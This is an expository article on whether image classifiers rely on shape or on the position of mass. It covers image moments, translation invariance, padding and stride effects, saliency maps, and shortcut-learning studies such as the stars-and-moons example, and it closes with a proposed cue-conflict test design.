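# Whether image classifiers rely on shape or on the position of mass, and what saliency maps show

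## Shape, centroid and invariance

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the network returns the right labels. Suppose a network has trained on pictures of white squares and white triangles against a black background, and then sorts a thousand new pictures of the same kind without a mistake.

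The perfect score doesn't show which rule the network applies. The network may respond to shape, meaning the form of an object's outline wherever the object is in the image. But it could score just as well by adding up the bright pixels, if the squares in this collection happen to cover more area, or by measuring where the bright pixels lie. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails once an accidental regularity in that data is removed. Such shortcuts are easy to find in pictures of simple shapes, because measuring mass and position takes very little arithmetic.

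### From pixels to a class score

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Here are a square and a triangle on grids of seven by seven, with 1 for white and 0 for black:

```
Square            Triangle
0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0     0 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0     0 0 1 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 1 0 0     0 1 1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
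0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of such a grid. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a convolution layer as connecting each unit to a small patch of the input and sharing the weights across space. For example, a filter might have three by three weights, with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. Over the middle of the white square, the two sides cancel and the sum is 0. The sum reaches +3 along the left edge and −3 along the right edge. Most networks then replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, which leaves a new grid (a feature map) that is bright along the left side of the square.

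Sharing weights greatly reduces how many are needed. By the formula in Duarte's (2023) lecture slides, *Convolutional neural networks*, sixteen such filters on a greyscale image need 160 weights, whatever the image's size.

Pooling shrinks a feature map. Max pooling replaces each small block with its largest value, average pooling replaces each block with its mean, and global average pooling reduces the whole map to a single mean.

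A dense layer has a separate weight for every position of its input. Sixteen dense units on an image of 28 by 28 pixels need 12,560 weights. The last layer, usually dense, produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In the standard example of Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in *Interpretability*, the network turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 class scores.

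The dense layer deserves the most attention here. Because it can weight the bottom row differently from the top row, it can measure position directly. (Convolution layers can also pass on some information about absolute position, for instance through the zeros that pad the border of the image.)

### Mass, centre and spread

An image moment is a sum of pixel brightness times powers of the coordinates. Write f(x, y) for the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, counting both from zero at the top left. The moment of order zero is the total mass:

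m₀₀ = Σ f(x, y)

The two moments of order one weight each pixel by its column or its row:

m₁₀ = Σ x · f(x, y)  and  m₀₁ = Σ y · f(x, y)

Dividing them by the mass gives the centroid, the average pixel position weighted by brightness:

x̄ = m₁₀ / m₀₀  and  ȳ = m₀₁ / m₀₀

Moments of order two measure spread. They are easiest to read after moving the origin to the centroid, which turns them into what Suk (2016), in *2D and 3D Image Analysis by Moments*, and the rest of the field call central moments:

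μ₂₀ = Σ (x − x̄)² · f(x, y),  μ₀₂ = Σ (y − ȳ)² · f(x, y),  μ₁₁ = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) · f(x, y)

The triangle above has 1, 3 and 5 white pixels in rows 2, 3 and 4, so its mass is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and m₀₁ = 2·1 + 3·3 + 4·5 = 31. Its centroid is at height 31/9, or about 3.44. The same sums for both figures are as follows.

| Quantity | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Mass m₀₀ | 9 | 9 |
| Centroid, column x̄ | 3 | 3 |
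| Centroid, row ȳ | 3 | 3.44 |
| Horizontal spread μ₂₀ | 6 | 12 |
| Vertical spread μ₀₂ | 6 | 4.22 |
| Diagonal term μ₁₁ | 0 | 0 |

The square and triangle in this dataset have the same number of white pixels, occupy the same three rows and share a vertical axis, but the triangle has more of its mass near its base, so its centroid is almost half a pixel lower. A single dense unit whose weights equal the row numbers computes m₀₁, which is 27 for the square and 31 for the triangle. A cutoff of 29 therefore separates the two classes perfectly, without any filter for edges or corners.

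### Why shape and the position of mass overlap

Aligning the centroids as well removes the difference in ȳ, but the horizontal spread still differs by a factor of two. Matching the spread too leaves a difference in some moment of order three or higher. Some moment will always differ unless the two images are identical. This follows from a theorem in *Visual Pattern Recognition by Moment Invariants*, where Hu (1962) stated that if an image's brightness is piecewise continuous and is zero outside a finite region, the image determines its full sequence of moments and that sequence determines the image.

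For a grid of pixels, a finite list of moments is enough to determine the image. Take a strip of three pixels at positions 0, 1 and 2, with unknown brightnesses a, b and c. The moments of order zero, one and two are a + b + c, b + 2c and b + 4c. If they equal 6, 10 and 20, subtracting the second from the third gives 2c = 10, so c = 5, b = 0 and a = 1. Boutin and Huang (2012) proved the general version in *The Pascal Triangle of a Discrete Image*. They write each pixel's position as a complex number z = x + iy and show that N moments determine an image of N pixels at known, distinct positions. These moments are the sums of brightness times z⁰, z¹ and so on up to zᴺ⁻¹. The equations always have exactly one solution because their coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible whenever the positions are distinct.

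In practice the recovery is fragile. Boutin and Huang warn of rounding errors, which arise because the last of the 49 moments on the seven-by-seven grid weights the corner pixel by more than 10⁴⁴, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits. The low-order moments are least affected, but *IM* (2022), a description of a software package for computing moments, notes that they capture only the gross features of an image and that detail needs higher orders.

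An outline describes where the bright pixels lie, so shape and position of mass are not separate properties of an image. An experimenter can instead ask how much of the layout a network uses: just the mass, or also the centroid, the spread, or enough fine detail to tell a corner from a curve.

Some measures fall between shape and the position of mass. Suk lists the quantity (μ₂₀ + μ₀₂) / m₀₀², the total spread about the centroid relative to the squared mass, which stays the same when a figure moves, turns or changes size. It equals about 0.159 for an ideal filled disc, 0.167 for a square and 0.192 for an equilateral triangle. A network that computed only this number, with a cutoff at 0.18, would separate squares from equilateral triangles at any position, size and angle, and would pass most tests for shape recognition. But it would also label a rectangle √3 times as long as it is wide as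 a triangle, because the two have exactly the same value.

That is partly a shape rule, because the number depends on the object's outline and not on its position. But the rule is very coarse, and only a figure outside the training set reveals this. Experimenters often build such figures on purpose. A cue-conflict test, for example, uses images in which two cues that agreed in training point to different classes.

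The idea of recognising patterns from a few coarse numbers is old. Hu wanted to recognise geometrical patterns and letters regardless of position, size and orientation. He believed that a few invariants would be enough for many applications, and illustrated this with a simulation program that used only two.

### Invariance and equivariance

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes correspondingly. If T shifts the image, invariance means f(T(image)) = f(image), and equivariance means f(T(image)) = T′(f(image)), where T′ is the matching shift of the output. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which T′ leaves the output unchanged.

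If a figure moves two columns to the right, its centroid does too, so the centroid is equivariant under translation. The figure's central moments do not change, so they are invariant, which Hu stated as a theorem.

Convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same filter everywhere, so a pattern that moves produces the same response at its new place. Duarte adds that no other linear operation has this property. Convolution alone does not discard position, since a feature map still records where each edge lies, and a dense layer on top can use this information. Global average pooling discards position, and *Symmetry-aware Neural Architecture for Embodied Visual Navigation* (2021) concludes that a stack of convolution layers ending in such pooling is invariant to translation.

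However, border effects and downsampling can both break this invariance. For example, a layer that keeps every second pixel turns the row 0 0 1 0 0 0 into 0 1 0. Shifting the row by one pixel, to 0 0 0 1 0 0, changes the output to 0 0 0 because the layer drops the bright pixel. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) calls pooling "equivariant by nature" and argues that it therefore cannot guarantee invariance. The conclusion is right, but the premise is slightly too strong, because pooling that also downsamples is exactly equivariant only for shifts by whole multiples of its step.

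Networks can also learn these properties from data. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) cites Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that the internal responses of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, are equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation, although nobody designed them to be. Duarte cautions that the architecture of most convolutional networks does not make them invariant to translation, but they can become so by training on data with that regularity.

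An acquired invariance is harder to establish than a built-in one, because invariance is a claim about every image and every shift within some range, and a test covers only a sample of them. In the earlier example of the row-weighted unit, moving the square or the triangle sideways does not change m₀₁, so a tester who tries only sideways shifts will find perfect invariance. But moving the square down one row increases its sum from 27 to 36, past the cutoff of 29, and the unit labels it a triangle. Moving the triangle up one row reduces its sum to 22, and the unit labels it a square.

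Recording only the labels hides even more. Raising the square by one row lowers its sum by a third, from 27 to 18, but the label stays correct. A tester who happened to raise squares and lower triangles would see no errors and might report that the network ignores vertical position, even though its scores change when the shapes move.

Invariance alone also does not make a feature useful. Suk points out that a feature equal to zero for every image is perfectly invariant but useless. Hu observed that a method completely independent of orientation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Finding that a network's output does not change under some transformation therefore means little unless the output still differs between classes.

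### Pictures of what a network responds to

Experiments with moved or altered images examine only a network's outputs. Another approach is to compute a picture from the network's weights and inspect it. Researchers have found shortcuts this way. Farhadi and Pratt cite 2016 work by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin on a classifier that was meant to tell wolves from dogs but instead distinguished images with snow from those without. However, such pictures may also contain artefacts, which are features that come from the method, the architecture or the input rather than from the learned rule.

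A saliency map gives each pixel of a particular input image a number for its influence on the network's output. There are several ways to compute one:

- The plain gradient map measures how much the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. In the version that Farhadi and Pratt teach, one takes the absolute value and, for colour images, the largest value over the three colour channels.
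- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness, so a black pixel always gets zero.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the layers but lets only positive values through at each ReLU, which gives cleaner-looking pictures.
- Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a chosen layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map, uses the averages as weights and adds up the weighted maps into one coarse picture of the regions that matter.

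The plain gradient of the row-weighted unit is the same for every input, with horizontal stripes that brighten towards the bottom. Multiplying this gradient by the input produces a neatly outlined square or triangle, although the unit's output depends on the outline only through the row sums. Convolutional networks add a further complication because their filters can respond to edges even before training.

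Activation maximisation generates an image that makes a chosen unit or class score as large as possible, rather than explaining an existing image. It usually starts from a blank image, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats, with a penalty that keeps the pixel values within bounds. *ShapeShop* (Hohman, Hodas and Chau, 2017) is an interactive tool based on this method. The user picks training images, and the tool trains a model on them and generates one image per class. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) describes a variant that searches for a batch of images that all activate a unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible, which shows which changes the unit is invariant to.

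A metamer is an image that differs from a reference image but produces nearly the same internal response in the network. Metamers for the row-weighted unit are easy to make by hand. Shuffling the pixels within each row of the triangle breaks the figure into scattered dots but keeps m₀₁ at exactly 31.

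## Networks trained to measure centroid and radius

As the row-weighted unit shows, a network with a dense layer can easily compute the sum m₀₁. The centroid is harder, because it also requires dividing that sum by the mass. Weighted sums and ReLU can only approximate this division, and only over the range of masses that occurs in training.

### The centre-of-mass task

Hosseini and Hosseini (2024), in *GeoPos*, trained small networks to report the centroid directly. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and show white points on a black background. In the seven datasets, points fill between 0.1% of the image (about one point) and 90% (about 922 points). Each dataset has 100,000 training images and 20,000 test images.

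The networks have one or two convolution layers with one or two 3×3 filters and a stride of 2. After the ReLU, a dense layer outputs the x and y coordinates of the centre. The training loss is the Euclidean distance between this point and the true centre. Every network was tested at all seven densities, including the six it had not trained on.

They compared plain convolution with two variants that receive pixel coordinates as extra input. CoordConv, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds one channel of column numbers and another of row numbers. Their own variant, GeoConv, adds a single channel containing the sum of both coordinates plus a random shift, which is meant to discourage the network from tying features to absolute positions.

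Averaged over all combinations, the loss was 274.1 for plain convolution, 218.0 for CoordConv and 117.1 for GeoConv. GeoConv's loss is therefore 57% below that of plain convolution and 46% below that of CoordConv. (The paper's text gives these two percentages the other way round.)

These averages suggest that plain convolution is bad at locating mass. But the detailed results for the smallest networks, with one layer and one filter, look very different at the density on which each network trained:

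| Density | White points (about) | Plain convolution | CoordConv | GeoConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.438 | 2.267 | 2.581 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 2.104 | 2.112 | 2.640 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.261 | 1.971 | 1.291 |
| 0.03 | 31 | 0.890 | 1.145 | 1.095 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 0.667 | 0.601 | 0.610 |
| 0.3 | 307 | 0.348 | 0.342 | 0.350 |
| 0.9 | 922 | 0.156 | 0.147 | 0.349 |

Plain convolution's loss is always within about 11% of the lowest, and GeoConv's is never the lowest. The huge average losses come from testing networks at densities they were not trained on. For example, the plain network trained at density 0.001 has a loss of 370 at density 0.1, 1,140 at 0.3 and 3,449 at 0.9.

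The loss roughly triples whenever the density triples, as expected if the network adds up coordinates without dividing by the mass. When an image contains one point, the sum of the coordinates is already the centroid, so omitting the division does not increase the training loss. With 922 points, the undivided sum is 922 times the centroid.

Adding coordinates sometimes improved this extrapolation and sometimes worsened it. Among networks trained at density 0.03 and tested at 0.9, GeoConv had a loss of 13.1, compared with 95.9 for plain convolution. Among those trained at 0.3 and tested at 0.9, GeoConv had a loss of 7.4, compared with 1.5 for plain convolution. Only one network was trained per combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

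The low losses at high density are also weak evidence that the networks measure the centroid. If the points fall uniformly at random, a single point is about 12 pixels from the middle of the image on average, but the centroid of 922 points is only about 0.12 pixels away. A network that always output the middle would therefore do well on such images.

### How position enters a convolutional network

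The networks in the centre-of-mass task all end in a dense layer, which can measure position by itself, so their success doesn't show that convolution alone can locate anything.

Consider a network without a dense layer. It has a stride of 1 and wrap-around padding, which means that a filter reaching past the right edge reads pixels from the left edge. The network then averages over all n positions:

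y = (1/n) Σₜ ReLU((h ∗ f)(t) + b)

Here f is the image, h the filter and b a constant called the bias. Shifting the image by s pixels, with wrap-around, moves the term for position t to position t + s. The sum contains the same terms in a different order, so y is exactly the same. This is true for any filter and for any number of such layers. Since the figure's centroid has moved but y has not, no later calculation can recover the absolute centroid from y. (The argument doesn't rule out measuring the spread about the centroid, because a shift leaves the spread unchanged too.)

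Practical networks rarely meet these conditions. Most use zero padding, which treats every pixel outside the image as 0. Take a strip of five pixels, numbered 0 to 4, and a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour. A white pixel at position 4 appears in the output at position 3. A white pixel at position 0 would appear at position −1, which is outside the strip, so it disappears. The maximum over the output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a single filter is enough to distinguish right from left. With wrap-around padding, the lost pixel would reappear at position 4 and the maximum would be 1 in both cases.

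Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed this effect on images. They placed an identical patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner and trained a network to classify its location. The network had one five-by-five filter, zero padding, ReLU and a global maximum, and it classified the two locations perfectly.

The effect reaches far into the image in networks with many layers, because each layer passes border information further inwards. A second experiment used small photographs in opposite corners of a black square, with an increasingly wide black border around the square. ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 18 layers, could still distinguish the corners with a border of 128 pixels. In a typical 224 by 224 pixel input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the edge. BagNet-33, whose units each receive input from only 33 by 33 pixels, failed far from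 the border, which supports the view that the information came from the border.

The same cue exists in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out that a noisy pixel has zero probability of being exactly zero, so the zeros in the padding mark the image's border.

A stride gives a network more limited information about position. If a layer keeps every second pixel, shifting the image by one pixel can drop a bright pixel and change even the global average, but shifting it by two leaves the average the same. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) proves that subsampling, not pooling itself, causes this sensitivity to shifts in every kind of pooling. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with max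 pooling over pairs. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3, while the shifted sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 2, 4, which is not a shifted copy of the first output.

The resulting errors are periodic. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* found that the accuracy of networks ending in global average pooling peaks at shifts that match the pooling stride and falls in between. These networks have information about position within each stride step, but the stride alone doesn't give them the centroid.

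A dense layer on the flattened feature map can make a network's output depend on position, even without borders or strides. Some normalisation layers, which rescale the values in a feature map, can have a similar effect. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a normalisation layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts only if it does not apply separate learned weights to different positions.

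### Position in networks trained on photographs

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether ordinary training produces networks that encode position. They froze the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a small readout on the feature maps to produce a picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other, whatever the input showed. The readout was one convolution layer with three-by-three filters and no padding.

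They scored the result with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the predicted values are in exactly the right order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the right one. On natural photographs, the readout scored 0.012 when it worked directly on the pixels, 0.742 on VGG's features and 0.933 on ResNet's. On a black image, the corresponding scores were 0, 0.751 and 0.987. Nothing in a black image distinguishes left from right, so the position information must come from the network itself.

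Deeper layers carried more position information, with the score rising from 0.101 for VGG's first block of layers to 0.657 for its fifth. Removing the zero padding from VGG reduced the overall score from 0.742 to 0.381, but the weights had been trained with padding, so part of the drop may reflect a general disturbance of the features. Adding padding to the readout itself is a cleaner test. When the readout worked directly on pixels, its score rose from 0.012 without padding to 0.274 with one ring of zeros and 0.397 with two.

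These scores measure what a readout can extract, and the classifier may not use that information for its labels. Kayhan and van Gemert tested use directly, with black images that contained a red and a green block. The correct class depended on which block was further left. In training, however, one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. The authors then tested a four-layer network on images with the usual placement and on images with the placement swapped:

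| Border handling | Usual placement | Swapped placement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wide zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Wide zero padding adds enough zeros for every filter weight to be applied to every pixel, so nothing is lost at the edge. With this padding or wrap-around padding, the networks could not exploit the placement, but with ordinary zero padding they mostly classified by vertical position in the image.

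The result without padding seems to conflict with *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which concludes that a lack of padding prevents a network from encoding position. Kayhan and van Gemert found that leaving out padding made the network rely on position almost completely. Their explanation is that an unpadded filter stops where it would overlap the edge, so pixels near the edge meet fewer of its weights. With a filter three pixels wide, for example, the outermost pixel meets one weight, the next meets two and the rest meet all three.

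Both findings can be right. On a uniform image, an unpadded filter gives the same response everywhere, so a readout cannot recover position. But even without padding, an object near the edge produces a different response from the same object in the middle. "Precludes" is therefore too strong for object classifiers, and removing the padding does not reliably remove position information.

More recent work has also found position information in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and usually attach a code for each patch's position. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) fitted linear formulas that predict a patch's position from its features, using microscope images of uniform materials, which have no natural top or bottom. For DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, the formulas consistently explained at least 80% of the variation in position.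 Some channels were almost pure ramps across the image, regardless of its content.

DINOv3 also showed the bias, although its position code expresses only relative distances between patches. Transformers trained with labels or captions showed much less of it. This suggests that the training task affects how much position information survives, and the same seems true of convolutional networks. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG to label every pixel instead of the whole image, the readout's score rose from 0.742 to 0.982.

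A model's output may still depend on position even if the model scores low on such formulas. CLIP, which is trained on captioned images, was one of the models from which linear formulas could recover little about position, but *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports positional bias in CLIP, including a version with a convolutional image encoder.

### Measuring the radius of a disc

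Researchers can detect information about position in large networks but can rarely trace how the networks calculate with it. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) chose a network small enough to explain weight by weight. It estimates the radius of a disc that is always in the centre of the image. The brightness of the disc and of the background varies from image to image, so a small bright disc can have the same total mass as a large dim one. If the disc always had the same brightness on a black background, the network could calculate the radius from total mass alone.

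The first version of the task was one-dimensional, with a bright pulse in place of the disc. The network had one filter with five weights, a bias, ReLU and a dense output unit. After training, the filter resembled a derivative, responding to changes in brightness, but the purpose of its bias and of the dense weights was not obvious.

The following strip of nine pixels is a simplified version of their analysis. The background is 0.2, and the pulse has a brightness of 0.8 and a radius of 1:

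```
Pixels 0 to 8:        0.2  0.2  0.2  0.8  0.8  0.8  0.2  0.2  0.2
Change, at 1 to 8:         0    0    0.6  0    0   -0.6  0    0
Plus a bias of 0.1:        0.1  0.1  0.7  0.1  0.1 -0.5  0.1  0.1
After ReLU:                0.1  0.1  0.7  0.1  0.1  0    0.1  0.1
```

The left edge leaves a peak whose height depends on the contrast. The right edge leaves a gap, where the value drops from 0.1 to 0. If the pulse were dimmer, at 0.5, the peak would shrink to 0.4 but the gap would stay the same. The bias has to be positive to create the gap, and small enough for ReLU to cut off the right edge even at the lowest contrast.

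The dense unit now only has to locate the gap. It gives positions 1 to 4 a weight of zero, which discards the peak, and positions 5 to 8 the weights 15, 5, −5 and −15. The weighted sum is 0.1·15 + 0·5 − 0.1·5 − 0.1·15 = −0.5. Adding a constant of 1.5, the average of the four possible radii, gives the correct radius, 1. If the radius is 2, the gap is one place further right and the output is 2.

Dagès and colleagues derived this pattern for the general case, with weights that are zero on one half and fall in a straight line on the other. The proof assumes clean signals, very fine resolution and weights that do not oscillate rapidly. The trained weights were close to this pattern but not identical.

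The authors describe the trained networks as difficult to understand and, to some extent, counter-intuitive, even though the problem looks trivial. The network's output depends on only one edge of the pulse, which it locates from a gap where a response is missing. To the authors' surprise, the network fails if the training data include dark pulses on bright backgrounds. The gap is then on the left, where the weights are zero, and the peak on the right makes the output depend on the contrast. If we exchange the brightnesses in the example, the network returns 4.5 instead of 1. The authors prove, under similar assumptions, that no choice of dense weights can repair this network.

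Their measurements agree. On noiseless pulses, the root-mean-square error was 0.54 pixels with bright pulses only and 1.51 pixels with both types. For discs in noisy 32-by-32-pixel images, the errors were 0.68 and 2.62 pixels, respectively. Using sixteen filters instead of one reduced the larger error only to 1.75 pixels.

A second convolution layer removes the obstacle in one dimension. In a hand-designed version, this layer reverses the sign of the first layer's output, adds the same bias and applies ReLU again. In the example, only one value of 0.1 remains, at the right edge of a bright pulse or the left edge of a dark one. Dense weights that rise in a V shape from the centre then give the radius in both cases.

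For bright discs, the trained filter detects edges in one diagonal direction. The largest dense weights lie in a cone on one side of the centre, with an angle of roughly 45 degrees. Within the cone, the weights depend mainly on the distance from the centre. The authors interpret this as a mixture of two methods, locating the edge along one direction and reducing noise by combining measurements along about a quarter of the perimeter. For networks trained on both bright and dark discs, they also suggest an explanation based on the perimeter, but say they do not entirely believe it.

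The bright-disc network uses the outline, since it responds to edges and ignores the total mass. But it measures the edge's position in the image, which equals the radius only because every disc is centred. In the nine-pixel example, moving the pulse one pixel to the right without changing its width raises the estimated radius from 1 to 2.

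## Stars and moons sorted by location

In the disc task, every disc was in the middle of the image, so a classifier could use the position of an edge instead of the radius. A classifier can also use position instead of shape if each shape appears only in its own part of the image. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) presents a small example of this.

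Each image showed a single star or moon on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The training set contained 2,000 images of each. Stars appeared only in the top-right and bottom-left quarters of the canvas, and moons only in the top-left and bottom-right quarters. A separate test set contained 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons, which could appear anywhere.

The fully connected network had three layers of 1,024 units and two output units. After five passes through the training set, it labelled every training image correctly and did well on new images with the same layout. On the test set with random positions, its accuracy was 51.0%.

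With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%, and on 2,000 images the score of a guesser typically varies by about one percentage point. But the network probably didn't guess. In about half of the test images, the object happened to be in a quarter where its class had appeared in training. These images looked just like training images, so the network should have labelled nearly all of them correctly. If so, it must have been wrong on nearly all the others, since 100% on one half and 2% on the other half average to 51%. A network that goes by location would produce exactly this pattern. (The calculation is approximate, because some objects straddle two quarters and the authors report only the average.)

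Stars and moons have the same average position, the middle of the canvas, so no cutoff on the centroid's row or column alone separates the classes. To classify by location, the network has to combine the two. If we measure the column x̄ and the row ȳ from the middle of the canvas, with ȳ increasing downwards, the product x̄ · ȳ is negative for stars and positive for moons.

A dense layer can separate the stars from the moons by location with a single unit. Weights of +1 in the two star quarters and −1 in the two moon quarters give a positive sum for every star and a negative sum for every moon. Training moves the weights toward this pattern because a pixel in the top-left quarter is white only in images labelled "moon". To recognise a star by its outline, a dense layer would have to learn what a star looks like at each position separately.

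The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a 2020 retelling by three of the paper's authors, argues that location and shape both solve the training task, so there is no reason to expect a neural network to prefer either. The training data does favor neither, but the architecture of a fully connected network is a reason to expect a preference.

### A convolutional network on the same task

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the stars and moons. It had three convolution layers, each with 128 five-by-five filters and a stride of 2, followed by global average pooling and a dense output layer. It scored 100% on both the training images and the images with random positions.

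According to a footnote in the paper, the design of a convolutional network rules out the location shortcut. Elsewhere, the paper claims only that convolutions make location harder to use. The weaker claim is correct in general, because a dense layer on a flattened feature map, zero padding and strides can all let the network use location.

For this network, though, the footnote is nearly right. After three layers, each unit receives input from a patch of 29 by 29 pixels. If an object is more than about 29 pixels from every edge, no unit receives input from both the object and the border, so the network can't use the border to locate the object. Because of the strides, the output changes slightly when the object shifts by a distance that isn't a multiple of eight pixels, but this doesn't indicate which quarter the object is in.

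The perfect score still doesn't show that the network recognised shapes. The paper points out that a third rule, counting white pixels, also solves the training task, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Global average pooling discards location but keeps mass. Averaging the output of a filter with equal positive weights over the whole image gives a number roughly proportional to the mass, and a cutoff on this number would also score 100% at random positions. The paper notes that randomising the size of the objects would expose such a rule, but its appendix reports no such test.

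"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" proposes never crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. By that standard, the convolutional network's result shows only that it doesn't depend on location. The fully connected network's result is more informative. It would have passed the test with random positions by counting pixels or recognising outlines, so its failure shows that it relied more on location than on either of those cues.

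### How centring a shape shifts its mass

Position can give away the class even if nobody puts the shapes in separate corners. Suppose an experimenter draws a square with sides of 24 pixels and a triangle with a base and a height of 24 pixels, and centres both by their bounding boxes. (A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that contains a figure.) The two boxes are identical, but their contents are not:

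- The square's centroid is in the middle of the box, 12 pixels above the base. The triangle's centroid is a third of the way up, 8 pixels above the base, so it lies 4 pixels nearer the base than the square's.
- The square's area is 24 · 24 = 576 pixels. The triangle's area is half of that, 288 pixels.

A network can therefore separate the two classes by the height of the centroid or by total mass, without any information about corners or slanted sides.

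Pointing half of the triangles downwards doesn't remove the location cue. The average centroid is then in the middle for both classes, so the class averages don't differ, but each triangle's centroid is still 4 pixels above or below the middle. The stars and moons also had a location cue that didn't show up in their average positions.

Random vertical shifts must be large to stop the centroid from separating the classes well. If each figure moves up or down by a random amount of at most s pixels, where s is at least 2, the best cutoff on the centroid's height has an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/s. That is 100% for shifts of up to 2 pixels, 60% for 10 and 55% for 20. The shifts don't change the area, which still separates the classes perfectly.

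Centring shapes by centroid instead of by bounding box moves the position cue to different pixels but doesn't remove it. The triangle's tip reaches 16 pixels above the middle of the image, and the square's top reaches 12. A pixel 14 above the middle is therefore white in every triangle and black in every square, so one dense weight is enough to separate them. The same thing happens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose makers centred each digit by its mass. A 7 has most of its mass near the top, so centring moves it down, and its foot ends up lower than the foot of a 1.

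Alignment can distort tests of trained networks, too. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) compared a reference picture with one that shared its shape and another that shared its texture. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights showed a strong shape bias. The suspected cause was pixel overlap, because the matching shapes had exactly the same position and size. Sensitivity to shape remained after changes in position and size removed the overlap, so alignment alone didn't explain the results.

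### A test with matched mass and centroid

A cleaner test needs two figures with the same area and the same centroid. A square with sides of 24 pixels and a disc with a radius of 13.54 pixels both cover 576 pixels. If an experimenter centres them on the same point, a classifier can't tell them apart by total mass or centroid.

The second moments of a square and a disc still differ. The total spread divided by the squared mass is 1/6 for a square and 1/(2π) for a disc, so the square's spread is π/3 times the disc's, or about 5% larger. This gap is unavoidable because a disc has the smallest spread of any uniformly bright figure with the same area.

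Other pairs come closer, such as an equilateral triangle and a plus sign made of five equal squares, which have relative spreads of 0.192 and 0.193. Each figure's horizontal and vertical spreads are equal, but for the same area, the plus sign's outline is about 18% longer. A convolutional network could measure this difference by adding up the responses of its edge filters. Hu's theorem implies that some difference always remains, so matching only ensures that a network needs finer detail to find it.

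With the square and the disc, the test could go as follows:

1. Train a network on squares and discs with the same distribution of positions. This varies shape alone and shows whether the network can learn it.
2. Train a second network on squares only, with the left half of the image as one class and the right half as the other. This varies position alone.
3. Train several new networks, with different starting weights, on squares on the left and discs on the right. Both cues now predict the class perfectly.
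4. Test the networks from step 3 on squares on the right and discs on the left, and count how many labels agree with the shape and how many with the position.

The first two steps matter because a network that cannot learn shape would also follow position in step 4. The table below gives the percentage of labels that match the shape, for a network from step 3 that follows a single rule.

| Test images | Shape rule | Position rule | Guessing |
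|---|---|---|---|
| Same sides as in training | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random sides | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped sides | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The test placed the stars and moons at random positions, so a classifier that relied on position would be expected to score the same as one that guessed. Swapping the sides distinguishes the two, because a classifier that relied on position would then get every image wrong. Kayhan and van Gemert used the same kind of swap with their red and green blocks.

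This design is an illustration, so there are no results for it. It also shows why no single test can settle whether networks use position or shape in general, because the relative size of the two cues depends on the design. Moving the square to the other half of the image changes 1,152 pixels, 576 to black and 576 to white. Replacing it with a disc at the same place changes only about 104. By this crude measure, the position cue is about eleven times as large as the shape cue. If the two classes were only two pixels apart, the shift would change 96 pixels, and the two cues would be nearly equal.

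Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limitation in *DiagViB-6*, which reports a larger set of tests. Their program generates images of single digits and controls six factors independently: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of factors, a network learns to predict one factor from training images in which the two are tied together. The test images contain combinations that never occurred in training. The researchers chose the classes within each factor by intuition, so they do not claim to rank the factors by how well each serves as a shortcut.

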